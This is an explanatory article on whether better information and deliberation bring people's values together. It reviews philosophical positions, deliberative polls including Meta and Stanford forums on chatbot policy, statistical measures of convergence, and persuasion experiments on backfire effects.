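# Whether better information and deliberation make people's values converge

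## What it would mean for values to converge

People who disagree about politics or morals may hold different beliefs about the world, care about different things, or both. Their values converge when they become more alike in what they treat as mattering for its own sake and in how much weight they give it against other things that matter. Philosophers since the Enlightenment have argued over whether knowledge and discussion would bring this about. Over the past few decades, political scientists and psychologists have tested parts of the question using briefing papers, moderated discussions, surveys and, lately, AI systems that inform people or mediate between them. The answer matters for democracy. If political opponents differ mainly because they are ill informed, better information should in time leave them with fewer disagreements to settle by voting.

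### Values, factual beliefs and policy attitudes

A voter's views on a proposed carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on the carbon dioxide they release, can include a value, a factual belief and a policy attitude. Her concern about what a hotter climate will do to people is a value. Her expectation that the tax would cut emissions substantially is a factual belief, which could turn out to be wrong. Her support for the tax is a policy attitude, meaning how strongly she favours or opposes a proposal. Policy attitudes depend on both values and factual beliefs, so two people can oppose the same tax for different reasons. One may doubt that it would work, while the other expects it to work but cares more about the cost to families.

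A simple model makes the dependence exact. For each concern, multiply the weight a person gives it by the effect he or she believes the policy would have on it, then add up the results:

attitude = sum of (weight on a concern × believed effect on it)

Suppose two people judge a policy by its effects on emissions and household budgets. They start with different weights on these two concerns and different beliefs about the effects. Both then read the same trustworthy study and accept that the true effects are +3 on emissions and −2 on budgets, where a positive number is an improvement (lower emissions or more money for households) and a negative number is a harm.

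| | Weights (emissions, budgets) | Believed effects at first | Attitude at first | Attitude after the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | +4, −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | +1, −4 | −3 | −1 |

The gap between them falls from 6 to 3. The study removed the half of their disagreement that came from beliefs. The other half comes from the weights, which neither person changed. One still favours the tax and the other still opposes it.

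Two other people might have those same weights but never have thought about the tax, and assume it would have no effect. Both would start at 0. The study's findings would move one to 2 and the other to −1, so the same information that brought the first pair together would leave this pair 3 points apart. A researcher who recorded only attitudes would see convergence in the first case and divergence in the second, though nobody's values changed in either. This is a practical problem because most studies measure policy attitudes, not values.

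Once two people share the same beliefs, the gap between their attitudes equals the difference in their weights times the difference between the two effects, here 0.6 × (3 − (−2)) = 3. So the gap that remains among informed people depends on the policy as well as on their values. If the government returned most of the revenue to households and the harm to budgets shrank to −0.5, the attitudes would be 2.3 and 0.2. Both people would favour the tax, though their weights would be as far apart as before. Agreement on a policy is therefore weak evidence of agreement in values, and a policy that does a lot of good on one count and a lot of harm on another will divide people who would agree on a milder one.

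The model leaves out people who refuse to trade one concern against another at all, since no ordinary weight describes them. A weight can also depend on a factual belief, which the model doesn't show. Person 2 may value people being warm for its own sake, and give household budgets a weight of 0.8 because he thinks poor families would go without heating. Evidence that heating bills would stay the same could then change that weight without changing what he values. Information may also change a weight directly, as when someone reads about flooded villages and comes to care more about the people in them. Only this last kind of change would count as information making values converge, and only if it happened to people on both sides and brought them closer.

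### The attitude a fully informed person would hold

Political scientists who study deliberation use the term full-consideration attitude for the policy attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, it is the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests. If +3 and −2 were the whole truth about the carbon tax, and further thought didn't change anyone's weights, the full-consideration attitudes in the example would be 2 and −1. The pair who began at 0 reached them by moving apart. People's judgments can therefore improve by their own standards without converging, so a finding of no convergence does not show that a study's participants failed to learn.

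Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, because nobody has unlimited information or time. Researchers can see what people think after an afternoon or a few weekends of learning, but they can't tell how much more those views would have changed. The alternative is to estimate, as Larry Bartels did in a 1996 study of American presidential elections. He simulated how people would vote if they behaved like the best-informed people with the same social characteristics. This method assumes that well-informed and ill-informed people of the same background want the same things. If people who follow politics closely also have different values from those who don't, the estimated effect of information will include that difference in values.

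### Philosophers who expected agreement

In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of his posthumous history of the human mind, the French mathematician Condorcet argued that people can sketch humanity's future from its past, just as they predict events from known laws. He expected progress in the moral and political sciences to align each person's interest with the interest of all, and he held that nature links truth, happiness and virtue inseparably. Part of this is a forecast about institutions. Better laws would reduce conflicts between people's interests, much as the rebate did in the carbon-tax example, and could do so without changing anyone's values.

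John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. He thought human well-being could almost be measured by how many weighty truths people had stopped contesting. But he also thought that people who never have to defend an opinion lose their grasp of what it means, so he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents. His forecast was about opinions, and he hoped ways of living would become more varied.

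In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a discussion in which no force operates except that of the better argument and the participants' only motive is a cooperative search for truth. If they accept a norm under those conditions, he held, their consensus expresses a rational will, one that rests on interests they can all share. Where interests cannot be shared, he left room for compromise. His account is more a standard for judging real discussions than a prediction about them, but it presupposes that argument can settle questions of right conduct as well as questions of fact.

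The philosopher Michael Smith made the boldest claim about values proper in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates it. Smith claimed that all reasoners, including merely possible ones, would end up with the same intrinsic desires if they were neither ignorant nor mistaken about how to get what they want, and if their desires formed a general, coherent and unified set. Intrinsic desires are desires for things for their own sake, which is close to what "value" means here. Coherent people desire what they judge desirable, so if good arguments made their judgments about what is desirable converge, their desires would converge too. He thought that real people would come nearer to this condition as religious thinking lost influence and critical thinking improved.

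Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, distinguished several things that convergence could mean. Informed people might agree on what each of them has reason to do, given what each happens to want, and still want entirely different things. They might share only a general desire, such as the wish to live a good life, which settles no moral question, or they might share one as specific as a taste for a particular record played loud. Full information is unlikely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith dealt with this by counting a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that anyone who preferred wine would have reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel granted that this works for tastes. But people treat some preferences as ideals, which they would want to live up to even if they stopped feeling drawn to them. Smith's reasoners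 would have to agree both on which preferences are ideals and on the ideals themselves, and Sobel saw no adequate argument that they would.

Sobel's analysis also has the odd implication that if every rational agent desired only his or her own pleasure, they would count as having converged, even though they could still fight over the larger slice of cake.

Smith now says that his argument for convergence failed, and his reason bears on any claim about what informed people would think. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each examine the other's premises carefully and put their own views in order. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who asks which principles people could reasonably reject. We could say that one of them is mistaken if we could show that his premises lead away from what is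 truly desirable. But that requires already knowing what is truly desirable, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was meant to reveal. Smith still holds that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now tries to derive this from what it is to be an agent. Experiments on information and discussion come closer to testing his older argument, in which careful people reason from their existing moral convictions until they agree, but Smith no longer thinks that argument can work as a proof.

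### Philosophers who did not

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin quoted Condorcet's line about truth, happiness and virtue as an example of the belief he was attacking, that all good things must ultimately fit together. Berlin argued that people have many ends, some of which conflict, so they must give up some of one to have more of another, and no further fact determines how much. In terms of the model, everyone would still have to choose the weights, even with perfect knowledge of the effects.

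John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), gave a fuller account of why reasonable people disagree, attributing it to what he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting; people who agree on which considerations matter still weigh them differently; and people's life experiences shape how they weigh them. The first burden affects factual beliefs and the other two mostly affect weights, so more information would reduce only some of the disagreement. Rawls concluded that we should not expect agreement on many of the most important questions from "conscientious persons with full powers of reason, even after free discussion". He was thinking chiefly of religious and philosophical views about how to live, and he was more hopeful about agreement on basic principles of justice.

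In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2006) imagined a society whose members take rights seriously and argue about them in good faith. He expected them to go on disagreeing about questions of justice such as abortion, affirmative action, redistribution and the rights of criminal suspects. Two people may agree that free speech is the key to the question of racist hate speech and still reach opposite answers. Waldron said that this does not imply relativism. There may be a true answer about rights, as long as it is not so evident that nobody could reasonably deny it.

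Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objected to the ideal of agreement itself. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argued that every consensus is a temporary settlement that rests on power and excludes somebody. In her view, a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their position, without trying to end the conflict through argument. If she is right, researchers who find that a discussion group has converged should ask who gave way and why.

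### The circumstances of politics

People can agree to differ on many questions. Waldron's examples are the meaning of *Hamlet* and the doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. A society cannot leave a carbon tax or an abortion law open in the same way, because it has to act, and its members have to act together. Waldron calls this situation the circumstances of politics. As Latham-Gambi (2020) explains in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, it arises when people feel a need for a common decision or course of action but disagree about what it should be. The name echoes an older idea, the circumstances of justice. Philosophers from David Hume onwards pointed out that rules of fair distribution are useful only where goods are fairly scarce and people's generosity is limited, and voting is similarly useful only where people disagree.

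The disagreement also limits how a society may choose its procedures. It cannot choose whichever procedure gives the right result, because its members disagree about what that result is. As Latham-Gambi reads the argument, a constitution that built in one side's view of rights would exclude the other side from full membership. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's positive case for majority decision, which is that it gives each person's view equal weight and so is a way of respecting persons as well as of getting things done.

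The strength of that case depends partly on how information and discussion affect disagreement. Berlin opened his lecture by observing that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and that experts or machines can settle those. If political opponents turned out to weigh values the same way and differ only in their beliefs, a source of information good enough for everyone to trust, perhaps an AI system, could settle much of what elections now decide. Voting would then look like a temporary way of coping with ignorance. But if people still weigh values differently after information and discussion, a person who announces what informed citizens would want is in effect voting on other people's behalf.

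Even if citizens had identical values, they would still have to make decisions while the facts were uncertain, and their interests would still clash. Citizens with different values can agree on what they disagree about. Scholars of deliberation call this meta-consensus, and it may make a decision easier to reach and to accept.

### Deliberation and minipublics

Researchers cannot assemble ideal reasoners, but they can give ordinary citizens more information and time than they usually have. Deliberation here means discussion in which participants weigh reasons for and against with good information. Most everyday talk about politics falls well short of this, because people talk largely with others like themselves, know little about the details, and avoid the points on which they differ. Organizers therefore convene minipublics, groups of citizens selected largely by lot to resemble the population,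 and give them good information and time to discuss their disagreements.

A deliberative poll is a minipublic designed to measure how people's opinions change when they deliberate. As James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the method, describes it, an advisory committee whose members hold differing views on the issue sets the agenda and prepares balanced briefing materials. A random sample of people reads them, questions competing experts and deliberates. The participants then give their opinions in confidential questionnaires, and the researchers compare these with the opinions the same people held beforehand. The group makes no joint decision, so nobody has to give way to reach one. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports on the first deliberative poll, which brought 301 people from across Britain to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime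 and what to do about it.

The members of a citizens' assembly meet over several sessions, often spread across months, to hear evidence and then issue recommendations to a government or parliament, usually after a vote. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, they therefore have a reason to look for common ground. As a result, a large majority can support a proposal even if their values still differ. In the carbon-tax example, both people would vote for the tax with the rebate, though one gives most weight to emissions and the other to household budgets.

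## How to measure whether views have converged

To measure whether people's views have converged, researchers must decide what to ask about, which statistic to calculate and what to compare it with. These choices can determine whether the same discussion appears to have brought people closer together.

### What to ask

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll of people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the answers in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Some questions concerned factual beliefs, such as whether chatbots replicate biases in their training data. In others, participants rated a proposal from 0 to 10, such as letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations to improve the service without telling that person.

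A question about values would ask how much privacy matters compared with convenience. It has to force a trade-off, because someone who rates the two separately can give both a 10, which doesn't show how they weigh one against the other. Ratings of a policy proposal are easier to collect, but they mix values with factual beliefs.

### Which statistic to use

Researchers have not settled on one measure of disagreement. In 2017, Bramson and colleagues distinguished nine measures for opinions on a single scale, according to *SimPol* (2026), a simulation study of political beliefs in Europe. These measures include the distance between the two most extreme opinions, the spread of all opinions, the gap between groups and the amount of agreement within each group.

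A small example shows how much the results of the common measures can differ. Five people rate a proposal 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. In one scenario, each person then moves halfway to the mean of 5. In the other, they swap ratings, so the five ratings stay the same but different people hold them.

| | Before | Each moves halfway to the mean | They trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
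| Cal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Dee | 8 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Eve | 10 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Variance | 17 | 4.25 | 17 |
| Gap between the mean of Ann and Ben and the mean of Dee and Eve | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Mean reversion | | 1 | 0.59 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.2 |

Variance measures how far opinions lie from their mean. It is the sum of each person's squared distance from the mean, divided by one less than the number of people. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, each distance halves and each squared distance falls to a quarter, so variance falls by 75%. Of the measures in the table, a fall in variance is closest to what most people would mean by convergence.

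The gap between group means is the difference between the average answers of two groups. Reports on America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, use it to compare Democrats with Republicans. The gap can mislead if researchers form the groups from people's first answers. In the table, the gap between the pair who began low and the pair who began high shrinks more when people trade places than when everyone moves towards the middle, even though trading places leaves the five people disagreeing as much as before. Researchers largely avoid this problem if they group people by something else, such as party or country.

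The gap can also stay about the same while everyone moves in the same direction, which is called parallel updating. Support for the proposal about past conversations fell in all four countries. The mean rating went from 5.08 to 4.02 in Brazil, from 4.14 to 3.23 in Germany, from 5.04 to 4.34 in Spain and from 5.11 to 4.15 in the United States. The distance between the highest and the lowest country was 0.97 before the discussions and 1.11 after them.

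Three of those four means also crossed the midpoint of the scale, from just above 5 to below it. Among Americans, the share opposed rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. A group can cross the midpoint together without its members getting any closer to one another, so this turn in opinion doesn't show that views converged. Some of the new opponents may have moved from "don't know" rather than changed sides, since the share of Americans who gave that answer fell from 10.4% to 3.9%.

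Mean reversion is the correlation between where people start and how far they move, with its sign reversed. It is positive when people who start high tend to move down and people who start low tend to move up. In the table it reaches 0.59 when people trade places, even though the spread of opinion does not change. Economists mistook mean reversion for convergence when they treated faster growth in countries that started out poorer as evidence that poor countries were catching up with rich ones. Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, showed that this pattern can occur even if the spread of incomes never changes. When he measured the spread more directly, he found signs of divergence.

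Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, measures how well people keep their order relative to one another. It is the number of pairs of people that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. When the five people trade places, six of the ten pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so tau is 0.2. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It doesn't measure whether people agree more, because it stays at 1 whether everyone moves halfway to the mean or further away from it.

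Researchers who debate whether whole countries have polarized also measure clustering, meaning whether opinions fall into two camps, and alignment, meaning how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, the dispute over whether the public has polarized is largely about measurement, because some researchers look at alignment and others at spread. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, found that spread, clustering and alignment rank countries almost independently of one another, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. None of these measures shows whether people have come to see the options as lying along one line, which can happen while their favourites stay far apart.

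### Why a second survey makes people look more alike

Survey answers contain error. Someone who would usually answer 6 may answer 8 in a bad mood or after misreading the question. Many people who give extreme answers do so partly because of such errors, so on average their next answers are less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, warned that psychologists who measure the same people twice pay too little attention to it.

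Ibrahim and colleagues put the error at 35–40% of the raw variance within countries in their data. Error alone produces a good deal of mean reversion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that if everyone picked numbers at random in both surveys, mean reversion would be about 0.71, which is higher than the median they found in any group they studied.

Regression to the mean doesn't by itself reduce variance, because while some people's answers move back towards the middle, new errors push other people's away from it. But Goyal and colleagues found that people who only answered the same questionnaire twice still became more alike. In one poll variance fell on 69 of 71 questions, and in another on 43 of 44. Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for changes caused by taking part in an earlier survey.

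One explanation is that the first survey prompts people to think about its subject, which makes their later answers more consistent. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* tests this idea using a long-running survey of British households. After the first interview, people might follow the topic in the news or discuss it with friends, and replace an answer they made up on the spot with a settled one. The second set of answers would then contain less error. If error accounted for 35–40% of the variance and fell by a fifth, total variance would fall by 7–8% without any change in people's underlying opinions. That is not far from the median falls of 6.8% and 5.8% that Goyal and colleagues recorded.

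This explanation has little direct support. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, followed members of an Australian survey panel through repeated rounds of the same questions. Across 33 questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. They did drift slightly towards socially desirable answers, which could also make a group's members look more alike.

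The response scale may contribute to apparent convergence. A person who answers 9 out of 10 has one step to move up and nine to move down. In three datasets totaling 3,427 people, Epstein (2025) found that second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, by more than random error or regression to the mean could explain.

Other repeated surveys have not found this drift. NORC, an American survey organization, repeated a questionnaire almost a year later and found no sign that its panel members' opinions had become more extreme or more moderate. Pew Research Center (2021) found no evidence that membership of its panel had biased its estimates of party identification or voting. But people generally know which party they support, while many of the people Meta surveyed were probably thinking about rules for chatbots for the first time.

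Since the size of the effect is hard to predict, researchers need a control group that answers both questionnaires but doesn't deliberate. On the proposal about past conversations, the average rating among American deliberators fell by 0.97 points. The control group's rating also fell, so Chang and colleagues attribute only 0.60 points of the drop to the forum. In Germany, the control group moved about half as far as the deliberators, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

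### Two polls with control groups

Goyal and colleagues compared deliberators with controls in two polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, held in 32 countries in December 2022, was about harassment in the metaverse, a set of shared virtual spaces. Meta wanted to know how much responsibility the owners of such platforms have to protect people from bullying. The second was the 2023 poll on chatbots. The deliberators met online in groups of roughly five to twelve, and software managed the queue of speakers and gave each up to 45 seconds. The controls received no briefing materials.

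| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |

In the first poll, variance fell on 61% of the questions among people who deliberated, but on nearly all of them among the controls, who had discussed nothing. Without the controls, the poll would have seemed to show that discussion brought people somewhat closer together. When Goyal and colleagues compared the groups question by question, the change in variance was typically 4.0 percentage points higher among deliberators, so deliberation left people slightly further apart than a second survey alone would have.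 In the second poll, the comparison favoured convergence by 1.7 points.

Those typical differences are small, but the differences between questions are large. In the first poll, the changes in variance were spread three times as widely across questions for deliberators as for controls. In the second, variance fell by more than 10% on 20 of the 44 questions for deliberators and on 6 for controls. A researcher who asked about only a few proposals could have reported convergence or divergence, depending on which ones.

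The results for tau were much more uniform. It was lower for deliberators on 97% of the questions in the first poll and on 93% in the second. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They take it as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, whereas conformity would have moved everyone towards the middle without changing their order.

The size of the effect is easier to judge by counting the pairs of people who reversed their order between the two surveys. In the first poll, a tau of 0.248 means that about 38 of every 100 pairs of deliberators did so, compared with about 35 among controls. In the second poll the figures were about 34 and 31. Most of the reversals would therefore have happened without deliberation, which added two or three pairs in every hundred.

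The controls received no new material, so much of their movement was probably noise rather than reconsideration. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) describe rival accounts of survey answers. In one, people construct their answers during the interview. In another, they hold real and stable opinions, which they revise when they learn something new. Constructing answers and revising opinions both lower tau.

Subtracting the controls' result removes the noise only if deliberators' answers are equally noisy, and they may not be, since people who have spent hours in discussion may be tired when they reach the last questionnaire. Convergence can also lower tau without any extra noise, because when people's real opinions lie closer together, the same small errors reverse more pairs. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because noisier answers would have raised the variance, and in the second poll variance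 fell more among deliberators than among controls. A third survey some weeks later would help settle the matter. If people had reconsidered, most would keep their new positions, whereas noise would change people's order again.

Tau may also have fallen partly because the calculation pools people from different countries. If Spaniards as a group move further than Germans, many pairs of one Spaniard and one German will change order even if the order within each country stays the same. Chang and colleagues advise treating the 2023 poll as four separate deliberations.

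The researchers assigned volunteers to deliberate or to serve as controls (at random, according to Goyal and colleagues). But in 2023 only 38.9% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed the study, so the groups compared differed somewhat from the groups assigned. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds than people willing to fill in a second questionnaire. The German deliberators and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, by as much as 1.1 points.

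All of these statistics exclude people who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In the first poll, the share of such answers among deliberators fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, so some people formed an opinion during the event. Nobody knows whether they increased agreement or disagreement.

### What people said in the discussions

Goyal and colleagues also looked for the causes of opinion change in *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 deliberation that involved 38 American colleges and universities. In 116 small groups, 617 participants discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president, a wealth tax and cash grants of $1,000 a month for every adult. The researchers used two of OpenAI's language models to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. One model scored each statement for novelty and justification. The other recorded whether the speaker supported the proposal, opposed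 it or did neither, on a scale from 0 to 2.

They then related what people said about a proposal in each group to the change in that group's average opinion. When a group's statements averaged half a point more supportive than another's, its average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the 0-to-10 scale. The link was stronger in groups whose speakers justified their statements more. Novel arguments made no detectable difference. The pattern also held, a little more weakly, for the people who never spoke about the proposal, on average 28% of a group.

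Goyal and colleagues conclude that well-reasoned arguments have more influence, but they measure justification only by whether a statement includes examples or anecdotes supporting the speaker's point. A sound argument without an example might therefore score lower than a vivid story.

The study is observational, and this event had no control group. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials, so what they said may reflect the change rather than cause it. Looking only at the silent participants reduces this problem but does not remove it, because they read the same materials. The coding is uncertain too. When four graduate students judged the stance of 40 statements, all four agreed on only 15. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model's rating was at least as close to the other raters' average as the individual student's was, so it codes stance about as well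 as a person does on a task that people find hard.

The analysis also measures which direction a group moved, not whether its members' views converged. Members of a group that heard many supportive statements could all have moved up the scale by the same amount and still disagreed as much as they did at the start.

### Questions to ask about a claim of convergence

- Did the researchers ask about a value, a factual belief or a proposal?
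- Does the statistic measure the distance between people? Variance and the gap between group means do. Crossing the midpoint, mean reversion and tau do not.
- If the claim is about groups, did the researchers form them from something other than people's first answers?
- Did a control group answer the same questions twice, and how much did its answers change?
- What share of the people invited to each group finished the study?
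- On how many of the questions did people converge, and did the researchers report all of them?
- What happened to the people who had no opinion at the start?
- Did anyone ask the participants again weeks or months later?

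## Testing what information does by itself

When people change their views in a deliberative poll, the cause could be the briefing papers, the experts or the discussion. To isolate the effect of information, researchers give it to some people, withhold it from others, and let nobody discuss it.

### A persuasion experiment step by step

In 2015 Rand Paul, a Republican senator running for president, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* calling for a flat income tax of 14.5%. He argued mainly that it would be fair, and promised to close loopholes and balance the budget. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) describes an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby to test whether the article changed anyone's mind.

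The researchers randomly assigned people to read either the article or nothing. They asked everyone to rate a flat tax on incomes above $50,000, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour), and asked again ten days later. They ran the experiment on 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and on 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers.

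Because the people who read the article were chosen at random, readers and non-readers should be alike on average in everything else. The difference between their average ratings therefore estimates the article's effect. The researchers calculated this effect separately for each party.

| | Effect at once | Effect after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
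| Mechanical Turk, Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Professionals, Republicans | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Professionals, Democrats | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which show how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Republicans and Democrats both moved towards Paul's position, which Coppock calls clear evidence of "persuasion in parallel". But on Mechanical Turk, Republicans moved about twice as far, and they already favoured the flat tax by over a point more than Democrats did. The article therefore widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, more than chance would usually produce, and the gap was still that much wider ten days later. Among the professionals, the difference between the parties' responses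 was too small to distinguish from chance.

### The claim of parallel updating

Coppock claims that people from different groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. He separates a strong form of this claim, in which the effect is exactly equal for everyone, from a weak form, in which no group moves away from the information. He gives up the strong form, since a large enough experiment will always find some difference, but he thinks the difference between an effect of, say, 3 percentage points and one of 5 rarely matters in politics. His evidence best supports the weak form, which is compatible with the gap between groups narrowing, widening or staying the same.

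Coppock's doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), drew on 20 experiments, in which the average effect was 0.21 standard deviations. His book covers 23 experiments, on subjects that include free trade, immigration, drone strikes and the minimum wage. None of them found a group whose views moved against the information. Coppock describes a typical effect as about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a third and a half of it remains after ten days. He followed people for a month in only one study, where the effects shrank over the first ten days and then held steady.

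The claim covers facts and arguments about a policy, but not group cues, which are messages about who supports the policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican voters usually like it more and Democratic voters usually like it less. Paul's article identified him as a Republican, so a cue may explain some of the difference between the parties, though Coppock thinks the effect came mostly from the arguments.

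### Why researchers expected information to backfire

For decades many psychologists and political scientists expected the two sides to move apart. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students two invented studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Students on each side rated the study that agreed with them as better, a pattern called biased assimilation. Afterwards, supporters of the death penalty said they supported it more, and opponents said they opposed it more.

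Every student saw both studies, so the experiment had no comparison group. The researchers also relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who has just read a study she thinks is shoddy may feel firmer in her opinion even if she would give the same answer as before. Coppock makes both criticisms, but he accepts that biased assimilation is real.

Coppock disputes that people who dislike evidence must be unmoved by it. An earlier draft of his *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019) shows that biased assimilation can occur without any wish to protect one's opinions. For example, climate sceptics might think that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, and that a bad one has a 95% chance. Applying the rules of probability correctly to these badly mistaken assumptions, they would give a study about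 a 0.05% chance of being good if it found that climate change is real, and a 51% chance if it found the opposite.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported in 2006 that people's views on gun control became more extreme after they read about it. Participants chose what to read from four sources: the two main parties, the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. They mostly picked sources on their own side, so the two sides could have moved apart even if everyone moved towards what they had read. In a later study, David Redlawsk and colleagues assigned the amount of unwelcome information at random. Small amounts had no clear effect, but larger amounts moved people's views in the direction of the information.

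The best-known claim of this kind was what Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler called the backfire effect. In 2010 they reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had been found. Their design was stronger than the earlier ones because they assigned the correction at random, but other researchers could not reproduce the result.

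### The search for backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2018), they report that no correction made people more confident of the false claim. Nyhan and Reifler later joined them in further tests, which also helped turn scholarly opinion against the effect.

In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, the pair said people were especially ready to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. So a correction of a Democratic politician would move Republicans more than Democrats. If Republicans already doubted the politician's claim, the two groups would end up further apart, though both would be better informed.

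Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested arguments and evidence about policy as well as facts. In three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, they estimated the effects of information separately for supporters and opponents. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant.

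The gun control study is weak evidence on its own. Guess and Coppock ran it within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, during a national argument about guns, and most of its estimates were close to zero. The clearest exception was that evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who favoured them. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that a few people may move against the evidence even when the average does not. They used a statistical model to estimate an effect for each participant, and 93% of the estimates for supportive information were positive. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* repeated the calculation ten times, and the share ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%.

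Their death penalty study repeats the 1979 experiment with proper comparison groups. Some participants read one study finding that executions reduce crime and one finding that they increase it, while others read two inconclusive studies. Polarization would mean that the mixed evidence raised support for the death penalty among supporters and lowered it among opponents. Support was higher among those who read the mixed evidence than among those who read the inconclusive studies, by 0.19 points for supporters and 0.06 points for opponents on a 7-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study found neither polarization nor agreement.

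### Experiments in which the two sides drew closer

Some of Guess and Coppock's results look like convergence. In the minimum-wage experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos, and Guess and Coppock compared those who saw two on the same side with those who saw one from each. They asked participants how strongly they favoured raising the minimum wage, on a scale of 1 to 7, and what it should be in dollars.

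| | Opponents of a rise | Supporters of a rise | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos in favour, 7-point scale | +0.77 | +0.35 | narrows by 0.42 |
| Two videos against, 7-point scale | −0.13 | −0.48 | narrows by 0.35 |
| Two videos in favour, dollars | +0.60 | +1.40 | widens by 0.80 |
| Two videos against, dollars | −0.70 | −1.70 | narrows by 1.00 |

On the 7-point scale, people who disagreed with the videos moved more, which brought the sides closer. But supporters who saw one video from each side already averaged 6.34 out of 7, so supporters had little room to become more favourable. The dollar question left them more room, and on that question the same two videos in favour moved the sides further apart. Of the four changes in the gap, only this widening is clearly larger than chance would produce.

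A campaign that gives everyone one-sided videos may narrow the gap because some of its audience already agrees, but we learn little from it about what people would think after hearing both sides. Guess and Coppock had a comparison group watch videos about routine features of state wage laws. Among people who watched older presenters argue each side of the question, opinions on the 7-point scale had 62% more variance than in the comparison group. With younger presenters, the variance was the same as in the comparison group, so it is hard to say whether balanced argument or the particular presenters spread opinions.

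The death penalty experiment provides firmer evidence of convergence. Two studies suggesting that executions increase crime lowered support by 0.65 points among supporters and by 0.08 among opponents, which narrowed the gap of roughly 4.1 points between the groups by about 0.57. Opponents were already near the bottom of the scale, which explains part of the result, but supporters did move towards them.

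### Why learning the same thing need not end disagreement

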